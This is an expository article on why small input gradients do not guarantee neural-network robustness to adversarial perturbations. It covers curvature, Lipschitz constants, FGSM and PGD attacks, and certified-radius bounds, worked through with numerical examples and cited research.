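# Gradient variation and the robustness of neural networks to input perturbation

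## What do gradient size and gradient variation measure?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. It is robust to input perturbation if small changes to the input do not change that class. Many accurate networks are not robust. In 2013 and 2014, two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently showed that a deliberately computed change, in images often too small to see, can make a classifier return the wrong class. Szegedy's group called the altered inputs adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, which is why researchers call them attacks even when nobody intends harm.

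Gradient size measures how fast a network's output starts to change as the input moves away from a given point. Gradient variation measures how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, and so how far from that point the original gradient still gives a good estimate of the change in output. An attacker moves the input a finite distance, so both affect robustness, and a small gradient alone does not guarantee it.

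### A classifier with two features

A perturbation is a vector δ that an attacker adds to the input x. The perturbation budget ε caps its size in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. For example, the perturbation (−0.3, +0.4) has ℓ2 size 0.5 and ℓ∞ size 0.4. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) uses this budget.

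Consider a classifier with two input features, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. It gives class A the score x₁ and class B the score 4·s(x₂), then picks the class with the higher score. Here s(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) is the softplus function, a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative t and approaches t for large t. At the input (2, −1), whose correct class is A, the scores are 2 and 1.25. The margin m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, here 0.75. With more than two classes, there is one margin for each incorrect class, and the smallest determines whether the classifier is correct.

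Training reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. It is 0.39 at (2, −1) and reaches log 2, about 0.69, where the margin is zero. The perturbation (−0.3, +0.4) moves the input to (1.7, −0.6), which lowers the margin to −0.05, raises the loss to 0.72 and changes the answer to B. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is enough to fool the classifier at this input.

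### Gradient size and the Lipschitz constant

The input gradient g of a function lists its slopes, one for each input feature. At (2, −1), the gradient of the margin is (1, −1.08). Its ℓ2 size ‖g‖ is 1.47, so a very short step of length r can lower the margin by at most about 1.47r. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the relevant size is the sum of the absolute slopes, 2.08, because the attacker can move every feature by the full ε at once.

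A gradient describes a function at one point, whereas the Lipschitz constant L₁ is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all inputs (global) or over a region (local). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex region is the supremum of its gradient norm there. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The table illustrates this relationship with two one-variable functions, softplus and ReLU. ReLU is the function max(0, t), a very common building block of networks.

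| t | Softplus value | Softplus slope | Softplus second derivative | ReLU slope | ReLU second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 | jumps from 0 to 1 | undefined |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1 | 0 |

Softplus has a global Lipschitz constant of 1 because its slope approaches 1 without reaching it. Between −4 and −1, its local constant is 0.27. In the two-feature classifier, the margin has a global constant of √(1² + 4²) = 4.12 and a local constant of 2.24 within distance 1 of the input (2, −1).

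Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius, a distance within which the answer provably cannot change. The radius is 0.75/4.12 = 0.18 with the global constant and 0.33 with the local one. The nearest point where the answer changes is 0.47 away, so both certificates are valid but conservative. Brau and colleagues' general theorem uses the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores and divides the smallest margin by √2·L in the ℓ2 case. Here L is 4 and the radius is 0.13, a little smaller than with the global constant, but the formula needs only one constant however many classes there are.

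### How fast the gradient changes

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.27 at t = −1 to 0.50 at t = 0. The second derivative of softplus gives the rate of that rise at each point, and its largest value is 1/4, at t = 0. This is the curvature constant L₂ of softplus, the Lipschitz constant of its gradient. Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/4. They correct a figure of 1 from earlier work, which would overstate L₂ fourfold.

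With several features, the second derivatives form a matrix, the input Hessian H, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along feature i changes as feature j changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At (2, −1), the margin's Hessian has eigenvalues 0, along x₁, and −0.79, along x₂. In the attack above, the gradient alone gives a margin of 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.43 = 0.02 after the step δ = (−0.3, +0.4), which would leave the answer at A. The true margin was −0.05, and the quadratic term ½δᵀHδ, which equals −0.06, accounts for nearly all of the difference. The margin's curvature constant over all inputs is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value.

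An attacker wants a lower margin or a higher loss, so harmful curvature is negative in the margin and positive in the loss. The symbol ν usually stands for the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, and its value at (2, −1) is 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, one for each input value. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that only a few of them are large. When all the eigenvalues are near zero over a neighbourhood, the loss there lies close to its tangent plane, a property called local linearity.

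### The ReLU case

If ReLU replaces softplus, the margin becomes x₁ − 4·max(0, x₂), which is 2 at (2, −1). The gradient is (1, 0) there and wherever x₂ is below zero, and (1, −4) wherever x₂ is above zero. The Hessian is zero on both sides, because the gradient changes only at the line x₂ = 0, where it jumps by 4. A larger ReLU network consists of many such flat pieces joined at creases, and a second derivative taken inside a piece does not measure the change in gradient at the creases.

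ReLU has no finite curvature constant either. Its slope changes by 1 between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 5 times the distance moved. Between −0.01 and 0.01 the slope still changes by 1, which is 50 times the distance moved.

The Hessian of the *loss* can be nonzero even where the scores are linear, because cross-entropy is itself curved. In the ReLU classifier at (2, −1), its largest eigenvalue is about 0.1. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses the chain rule to show that ReLU and the linear layers add no curvature almost everywhere, so all the curvature in the earlier layers comes from the output layer. The pointwise loss Hessian of a ReLU network therefore depends on the slopes of the current linear piece and the curvature of the loss function, and gives no information about where the next crease lies.

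Comparing gradients a finite distance apart avoids this problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the gradient of the loss at x and at x + hz, for a direction z and a finite step h, and divide the difference by h. The same calculation on the margin of the ReLU classifier, starting at (2, −1) and moving along x₂, gives 0 for h = 0.5 and 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7 for h = 1.5. The result depends on the step length, which should therefore be comparable to the distance the attacker can move the input.

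### Curvature in the weights

Much of the literature on "curvature" or "flatness" refers to the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights around which the loss barely rises when the weights change and the inputs stay fixed. In a linear model, the output depends on the product of w and x, so, as Walter and colleagues point out, one can rewrite a small change in x as a small change in w. Some authors extend this intuition to deep networks. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025), for instance, bases a training method on the premise that flatter minima generally provide robustness to adversarial perturbations.

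Rescaling a network's weights can change how the loss gradient varies with the weights without changing how it varies with the input, so the two need separate names. For example, the ReLU margin x₁ − b·max(0, a·x₂) is the same function with a = 1 and b = 4 as with a = 10 and b = 0.4, so it has the same input gradients and the same adversarial examples. Yet at the input (2, 0.25), the second derivative of the loss with respect to b rises from 0.012 to 1.2. Stutz and colleagues ran the equivalent test on a CIFAR-10 network whose weight Hessian had a largest eigenvalue of 1,990. Scaling the weights up lowered this to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but robustness did not change. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) uses a different symmetry, in which adding the same row to every row of the last layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but can make one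 popular flatness measure arbitrarily large.

Weight flatness is still relevant to robustness. When Stutz and colleagues measured it on the loss under attack, relative to the size of the weights, flatter networks tended to be more robust on new images. Walter and colleagues derive a robustness guarantee from weight flatness in the last layer, but it holds only in a neighbourhood of the input. Their formula also shows that the loss gets flatter as the network grows more confident, whether or not it is right, which explains why attacks often end in wide flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

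In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) criticize researchers for often treating the two curvatures in isolation. They link the two by proving that larger learning rates lead to a smaller expected top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. The proof assumes training near convergence in a stable regime, a twice-differentiable loss and a further condition on how the layers scale. They study the stability of explanations, the maps of which features mattered, rather than whether the predicted class stays the same under attack.

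### Attacks, adversarial training and two kinds of accuracy

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving each feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.35, it moves the softplus classifier's input from (2, −1) to (1.65, −0.65), where the margin is −0.03. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and moving the result back inside the budget whenever it falls outside it. If the gradient were constant, FGSM would do as well as PGD under an ℓ∞ budget. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ε = 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, so the gradient was evidently far from constant.

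Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the training inputs and fits the network to the perturbed versions. Formally, it chooses the weights that minimise the largest loss any perturbation within the budget can cause. An attack only approximates that largest loss, so, as Brau and colleagues stress, the method can produce robust networks but can't guarantee that any particular network is robust.

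Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack can make this figure too high, so many researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Some of these use no gradients and so can expose gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples lie close by. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It may underestimate robustness, since an input without a certificate may still be robust. It counts only correct classifications because a certificate shows only that the network's answer is stable, even if that answer is wrong.

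### Two first-order defences

The older defences control only gradient size. One limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For a chain of layers, this constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, and a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product is easy to compute, but for an ordinary network it is typically well above the true constant. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose Lipschitz constant is 1 and train them for large margins. A single run then gives both an answer and a certificate that perturbations below a certain size cannot change it.

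Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard network has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24. However, a common method for computing the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Standard attention, the central component of transformers, has no global Lipschitz constant, and according to the tutorial, no transformer is known to have certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The highest reported uncertified robustness on CIFAR-10, 74%, comes from adversarial training on 300 million generated images.

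The other defence is a gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that penalizes large input gradients at the training points. It acts on sensitivity more directly than a limit on the weights does. Luo and colleagues note that it requires repeated differentiation and that its effect is often local. Their example is from image generators, where the penalty stabilizes training. As a defence against attacks, it had a poor reputation by 2018, when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that such methods either had not produced significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested extensively.

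## Why does a small gradient not guarantee robustness?

A gradient penalty lowers the slope of the loss at the training points. If the slope stays constant as the input moves away, an attacker needs a large perturbation to cause a wrong answer. If the slope grows, a small perturbation can be enough, even when the loss is nearly flat at the training point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this precise with two bounds that add curvature to the usual linear estimate.

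### The smallest perturbation in a quadratic model

Take a two-class problem and an input x that the network classifies correctly. Let ℓ(x) be its loss and t the loss at which the answer changes, which is log 2 for cross-entropy. The gap c = t − ℓ(x) is how much an attacker has to add. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x and ν the largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian H, assumed not to be negative. The corresponding eigenvector u, of length 1, is the direction in which the loss curves upward most. For a short displacement r,

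ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½rᵀHr.

The theorem treats this approximation as exact. It bounds the ℓ2 length α of the shortest displacement that raises the loss to t.

The lower bound comes from giving the attacker the best of both terms. The linear term is at most ‖g‖α, which a step along the gradient achieves. The quadratic term is at most ½να², which a step along u achieves. A successful displacement must therefore satisfy ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c, and solving for α gives

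α ≥ (‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For the upper bound, any successful displacement will do, since the shortest one can't be longer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues step along u, or along −u if that is the uphill side. The loss then rises by |gᵀu|α + ½να², which reaches c at

α = (|gᵀu|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1).

This formula replaces the full gradient size in the first formula with the slope along u. The two bounds are equal when the gradient lies along u. In the CIFAR-10 networks that the group measured, the gradient lies partly along u.

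A little algebra turns the lower bound into a form that is easier to read:

α ≥ 2c / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc)).

With ν = 0 the right-hand side is c/‖g‖, the ordinary first-order estimate. With ‖g‖ = 0 it is √(2c/ν), which is finite.

### What a smaller gradient buys

The table gives the distance to the boundary for c = 1 when the gradient lies along u, so that the formula is exact within the model.

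| Curvature ν | ‖g‖ = 1 | ‖g‖ = 0.1 | ‖g‖ = 0.01 | Ceiling √(2c/ν) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 3.58 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Without curvature, reducing the gradient from 1 to 0.1 moves the boundary from distance 1 to distance 10. With curvature ν = 4, the same reduction moves it only from 0.5 to about 0.68, and no further reduction can move it past 0.71. This limit holds for any gradient direction, because a step of length α along at least one of u and −u raises the loss by at least ½να², even where the slope is zero.

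Once the gradient falls below √(2νc), reducing it further has limited effect. At that threshold the distance is already 41% of the ceiling, so removing the rest of the gradient can increase the distance by a factor of 2.4 at most. For ν = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 2.8, so curvature already dominates at a gradient of 1. To double the ceiling, a designer has to cut ν to a quarter of its value or raise c fourfold.

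Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, and upper bound, c/|gᵀu|, on the distance to the boundary. These are convenient when the gradient is large, but they don't show the ceiling on that distance. For ν = 4, c = 1 and an aligned gradient of 0.1, they put the distance between −7,990 and 10.

### Where the quadratic model fails

For the softplus classifier from the previous section, the loss at the input (2, −1) has c = 0.31, ‖g‖ = 0.47 and ν = 0.64. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, c/‖g‖, is 0.65. The two quadratic bounds are 0.487 and 0.495, and the true distance is 0.471. Adding curvature removes most of the error, but the lower bound is still larger than the true distance because the quadratic model leaves out the loss's third and higher derivatives. The theorem therefore gives no certificate for a real network. A guarantee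 needs a limit on the curvature throughout a region, not just at x.

Multiplying both of the classifier's scores by 10 changes neither its answers nor its adversarial examples. But it raises the margin at (2, −1) to 7.5 and lowers the gradient of the loss from 0.47 to 0.008 and ν from 0.64 to 0.13. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is now 83 and the quadratic estimate is 3.3, while the true distance is still 0.471. Because cross-entropy flattens as a network grows more confident, both derivatives at x can be tiny without any gain in robustness.

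Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small gradients may be a sign of gradient masking rather than robustness, even though the bounds in their theorem, read literally, imply that smaller gradients mean more robustness. If the scores in the example grow large enough, the computed gradient rounds to zero and FGSM has no direction to follow.

### From one point to the whole ball

What links the gradient at x to the gradients around it is the curvature constant L₂. By definition, the gradient can't change by more than L₂ times the distance moved, so anywhere within distance ε of x its size is at most

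‖g‖ + L₂ε.

This expression therefore also bounds the local Lipschitz constant over the ball. For the softplus classifier's margin at (2, −1), it gives a bound of 1.47 + 1 = 2.47 within distance 1, a little above the actual value of 2.24.

The slope can reach this limit only at the full distance ε, so its average along the way is at most ‖g‖ + ½L₂ε, and the output changes by less than the limit would suggest. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove a version for networks with several outputs, with the Jacobian, the matrix of all the outputs' gradients, in place of g. They bound the effective sensitivity to a perturbation δ by a "clean" Lipschitz term plus ½L_J‖δ‖, where L_J limits how fast the Jacobian changes. As the perturbation shrinks, the second term shrinks in proportion and the first remains.

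The theorem defines its first term, the clean term, as a global Lipschitz constant, which already bounds the change in output at every distance and so makes the second term redundant. In the proof, however, the first term starts out as the size of the Jacobian at x, and the paper later uses it in that sense. With that definition, separating the two terms is informative. The paper's application is industrial sensors, where sensitivity can be useful. Some layers are meant to react strongly, so that a faulty reading stands out, and others weakly, so that the network can correct it.

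Without a bound on L₂, measurements at a single point don't limit what happens nearby. For a one-dimensional input x, a margin of 5·cos(20x) has value 5 and slope zero at x = 0, but it falls to zero at about x = 0.08. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for margin and loss. However large a margin and however small a loss one requires at a point, there is a classifier that meets both requirements and whose local Lipschitz constant exceeds any value chosen in advance. The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them.

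Asante and colleagues use the result to decide which training images need adversarial perturbation, since running PGD on all of them takes a lot of computation. They compare the network's scores on an image and on an altered copy, such as a flipped or shifted one, and divide the change in scores by the change in the image. They use this ratio instead of loss or margin to select images. The ratio can't exceed the network's Lipschitz constant on a ball that contains both images. They attacked only the 20–30% of images with the highest ratios and obtained robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of other adversarial training methods. However, a flipped photograph is much further from the original than an attack limited to 8/255 can reach, so the ratio measures stability over a far larger neighbourhood than the attacker's.

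### Global bounds are sound but loose

A global Lipschitz constant avoids the problem because it holds over the whole ball around x, whatever the curvature. The bound also stays fixed after training, so *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) computes it once and uses it to certify every input.

The computable upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant lie far above the true value. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) computed upper and lower bounds for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. Their upper bound was the product of the layers' constants, and their lower bound was the largest gradient norm at any of 200,000 ImageNet images. The two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷, because the product grows exponentially with depth.

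The lower bound seems to be the more realistic figure. In a two-dimensional problem small enough to sample at a million points, Khromov and Singh found a lower bound of 136, an upper bound of 389 and a densely sampled value of 144. For a smaller ImageNet network, they blended the 1,000 images with the largest gradients, which raised the gradient norm by a factor of less than two. This supports using gradient size as an indicator of robustness, since gradients measured at many real images appear to be a good guide to gradients between them. A small gradient at a single image still does not guarantee robustness, because the lower bound is the steepest slope in a whole dataset, and no sample of gradients can rule out a steeper one elsewhere.

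Some networks have rare steep directions. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs weights and a pair of inputs for which the ratio of output change to input change grows exponentially with depth. The ratio does not grow this way for random pairs of nearby inputs to the same network. Testing only random perturbations would therefore miss the problem, but an attacker who searches for the worst direction might find it.

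A local Lipschitz constant is the natural compromise, but *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is NP-complete, and so impractical for large networks. The CLEVER method, which Luo and colleagues describe, estimates it instead by sampling gradient norms at random points in the ball and using extreme value theory to extrapolate to the largest. The estimate can be too low, which makes the radius calculated from it too large.

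The other alternative is a proven upper bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes one layer by layer, using the range of values each unit can take within the ball to narrow the range of its slopes. Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on a randomly generated 30-layer network whose gradient norm at the chosen input was 0.0015. The product of the layers' constants was 3 × 10¹⁰. As they shrank the ball, their bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient norm at the centre. The gradient at the input is therefore the right measure for a small enough perturbation, but how small the perturbation must be varies from network to network.

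Xu and Sivaranjani also trained two small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one with a gradient penalty on the size of the Jacobian at the training points. At every radius they tested, from 1/256 to 1/2 in the ℓ2 norm, the penalized network had lower local Lipschitz bounds on average and failed less often under PGD. So a first-order penalty can flatten the network's function around an input as well as at the input itself, at least on an easy dataset. For the penalized network, certified radii from the local bounds were on average 6.14 times those from the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

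### Zero curvature is not enough either

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the curvature of its margin is zero. If it classifies x by the sign of the score wᵀx, the nearest point with a different answer lies at an ℓ2 distance of |wᵀx|/‖w‖. A small adversarial perturbation can therefore change the answer whenever |wᵀx| is much smaller than ‖w‖, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes.

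Under an ℓ∞ budget, small weights can still produce a large change in the score if the input has many features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who moves every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by ε times the average weight size times the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.25, the score changes by 9.8. Random changes of ±0.25 to every pixel would typically change it by about 0.35, because most of them cancel.

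The group demonstrated the effect on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell threes from sevens. The error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% with ε = 0.25. FGSM is the best possible attack here, since the gradient it follows never changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents the argument as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not a numerical accident. The argument also underlies proofs that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. According to *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), the key step in these proofs is to show that the gradient at the input is large.

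*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) objects to the theory on the grounds that some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples. The distance formula accounts for these classifiers. A linear classifier is robust at inputs where its score is large compared with its weights and fragile where it is small, so its robustness depends on the ratio of margin to slope, not on linearity alone.

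### Are networks "too linear"?

Generalizing from the linear case, Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks "are too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Designers choose units such as ReLU because near-linear networks are easy to train, and the group argued that the same property makes them easy to attack. This reasoning led them to FGSM, which, with ε = 0.25, fooled a network of piecewise-linear units on 89.4% of MNIST test images.

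They also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. When an adversarial example fooled both the network and a linear classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response fades with distance from a stored pattern, chose the same wrong class for 54.3% of the examples that fooled both.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that networks become more robust as the loss around the data becomes more linear. Much of the conflict disappears because the two groups compare a linear response with different alternatives. Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind a response that levels off. Their RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. In the quadratic model, levelling off is negative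 curvature of the loss along the attack direction. With c = 1, a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −0.6, the loss rises by at most 0.83, so an attack in that direction never succeeds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a linear loss with one that gets steeper, which has a positive second derivative. With the same c and slope, a second derivative of 4 moves the boundary from distance 1 to 0.5.

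For a given starting slope, then, a linear loss is worse than one that levels off and better than one that steepens. A small ν rules out the steepening kind. Levelling off would be better still, but every model Goodfellow and colleagues tried that levelled off enough to resist attack also had a high error on its training data. They saw another option in networks with a hidden layer. Unlike a linear classifier, such a network can be nearly constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points. It would then have both a small gradient and little curvature near the data, and they end the paper by calling for models that are "more locally stable".

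Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the hypothesis directly. Their algorithm finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a ReLU network changes from one linear piece to another. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. These lines crossed many linear pieces, typically more than lines of the same length in random directions. The gradient could still be roughly constant across many pieces, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. The average discrepancy was over 250%. If that figure is relative to the gradient at the image, the gradients along the line were on average at least one and a half times as large as the gradient at the image.

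Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. This is true of the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart share a tangent plane. But many small changes can still add up, because a perturbation only has to keep increasing the loss as the gradient changes, and FGSM fooled the networks they tested even though the gradient changed greatly along the perturbation. In the same experiments, networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance.

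## How far can the output move, given a bound on curvature?

Given the gradient at an input and a proven bound on how fast the gradient changes, we can bound how far the margin can fall and so compute a certified radius. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) presents three such bounds, each using one more derivative of the network than the last.

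### Three bounds on the fall in margin

Take an input x with margin m and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε.

The Lipschitz bound needs only L₁. The margin changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, so it can fall by at most L₁ε.

The curvature bound also uses the gradient g at x and the curvature constant L₂. As the previous section showed, the slope along the path averages at most ‖g‖ + ½L₂ε, so the margin can fall by at most ‖g‖ε + ½L₂ε².

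The Hessian bound also uses the Hessian at x and the Hessian's Lipschitz constant L₃, which limits how fast the curvature changes. Let κ be the margin's strongest downward curvature at x, which is the absolute value of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, or zero if no eigenvalue is negative. At distance s from x, the downward curvature is at most κ + L₃s. Integrating this bound gives a downward slope of at most ‖g‖ + κs + ½L₃s², and integrating again gives the bound on the margin's fall in the last row of the table.

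| Bound | What it needs | Largest possible fall in margin | Certified radius, softplus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | L₁ | L₁ε | 0.181 |
| Curvature | g, L₂ | ‖g‖ε + ½L₂ε² | 0.442 |
| Hessian | g, H, L₃ | ‖g‖ε + ½κε² + ⅙L₃ε³ | 0.450 |

The radii are for the two-feature softplus classifier at (2, −1), where L₁ = 4.12, ‖g‖ = 1.47, L₂ = 1, κ = 0.79 and L₃ = 0.38. The nearest misclassified input is 0.471 away. Most of the improvement comes from using the gradient. Adding the Hessian helps little because the curvature at the input, 0.79, is close to the bound of 1.

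The curvature bound is tighter than the Lipschitz bound when ‖g‖ + ½L₂ε is below L₁, which means

ε < 2(L₁ − ‖g‖)/L₂.

It therefore helps most where the network is much flatter at x than at its steepest point and L₂ is moderate. The Hessian bound is tighter than the curvature bound when

ε < 3(L₂ − κ)/L₃.

For the softplus classifier, these thresholds are 5.3 and 1.7, both far beyond the distance that matters. Neither threshold can be negative, since L₁ is at least as large as any gradient and L₂ at least as large as any curvature. For large budgets, the squared and cubed terms dominate and the plain Lipschitz bound is the tightest. Entesari and Fazlyab calculate all three bounds and keep the smallest, which adds almost no computation once they have the Hessian bound.

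The formula for the Hessian bound assumes the attacker can move in the steepest direction and the most curved direction at once, even if they differ. In the softplus classifier, the gradient points diagonally and all the curvature lies along x₂. Finding the single worst direction for the combined terms would raise the radius from 0.450 to 0.469, almost the true distance. In general, this requires solving a nonconvex optimization problem. Entesari and Fazlyab found that the gains in their experiments were modest for the computation involved, so they kept the simple formula.

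Curvature adds more to the bound under an ℓ∞ constraint than under an ℓ2 constraint with the same ε. The allowed perturbations form a box, and with n input values its corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√n. The gradient term can use the exact ℓ∞ measure, ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, but the later terms must hold at the corners and so use the ℓ2 distance. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that distance is 1.74. The L₂ term is 3,072 times as large as under the ℓ2 constraint, while the gradient term grows by a factor of at most about 55. Constants measured directly in the ℓ∞ norm could make the bound tighter, but the available methods mostly estimate ℓ2 constants.

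### A certified radius in closed form

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, had already turned the curvature bound into a radius. No attack of size ε can succeed while ‖g‖ε + ½L₂ε² is less than m. Setting the two equal gives a quadratic equation in ε, and its positive root is

r = (−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2L₂m))/L₂.

With several rival classes, one calculates r for each and takes the smallest.

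This has the same form as the lower bound in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' quadratic model, with the margin m in place of the loss gap c and L₂ in place of ν. It is a guarantee because L₂ limits the curvature everywhere, while ν is the curvature at x alone. The radius is smaller, however, because L₂ is usually well above the curvature at any particular input. As in the quadratic model, the radius is largest when the gradient is zero, and even then it is only √(2m/L₂).

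Suppose that m = 3, L₁ = 10 and ‖g‖ = 2. The Lipschitz radius is 3/10 = 0.3. If L₂ = 8, the curvature radius is about 0.65, more than twice as large. If L₂ = 200, it is about 0.16, and the gradient is no help. The two methods tie when

L₂ = 2L₁(L₁ − ‖g‖)/m,

which is about 53 in this case.

The tie point falls as the margin grows. With the same L₁ and ‖g‖, the Lipschitz radius becomes the larger one when L₂ exceeds 533 for an input with a margin of 0.3, but when L₂ exceeds only 5.3 for an input with a margin of 30. Curvature information is therefore most useful for inputs near the boundary, where the gradient has little room to change. It is useless if ‖g‖ is close to L₁, because the gradient then adds no information beyond the Lipschitz constant.

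The derivation compares the gradient at x only with gradients at other points. Entesari and colleagues therefore replace L₂ with a smaller "anchored" constant, for which one of the two points is always x. They do the same for L₁. For example, tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its anchored constant at 2, which is the steepest slope of any straight line from that point on the curve to another, is below 0.582. Anchoring significantly lowered the computed limits on both slope and curvature for MNIST networks of various depths.

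### Finding the nearest adversarial input exactly

A certified radius is normally a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the gap between it and the true distance is unknown. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) use a bound on curvature to compute a certified radius that sometimes equals the true distance.

They look for the point x′ nearest to x at which the margin is zero. Searching only among such points is hard, so they allow x′ to be anywhere and minimize

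½‖x′ − x‖² + η·m(x′)

for some positive number η. At any point on the boundary the added term vanishes, which leaves half the squared distance. The minimum over all points can't be larger than the minimum over boundary points, so every choice of η gives a valid lower bound on the distance. The method uses the η that gives the best one.

For an arbitrary network this would be no easier than the original problem, because the search could stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one and return a value that is too high. A curvature limit rules this out. If no eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian is anywhere below −K, then for η up to 1/K the added term never bends the function downward more than the distance term bends it upward. The whole function is therefore convex, and ordinary descent finds its global minimum.

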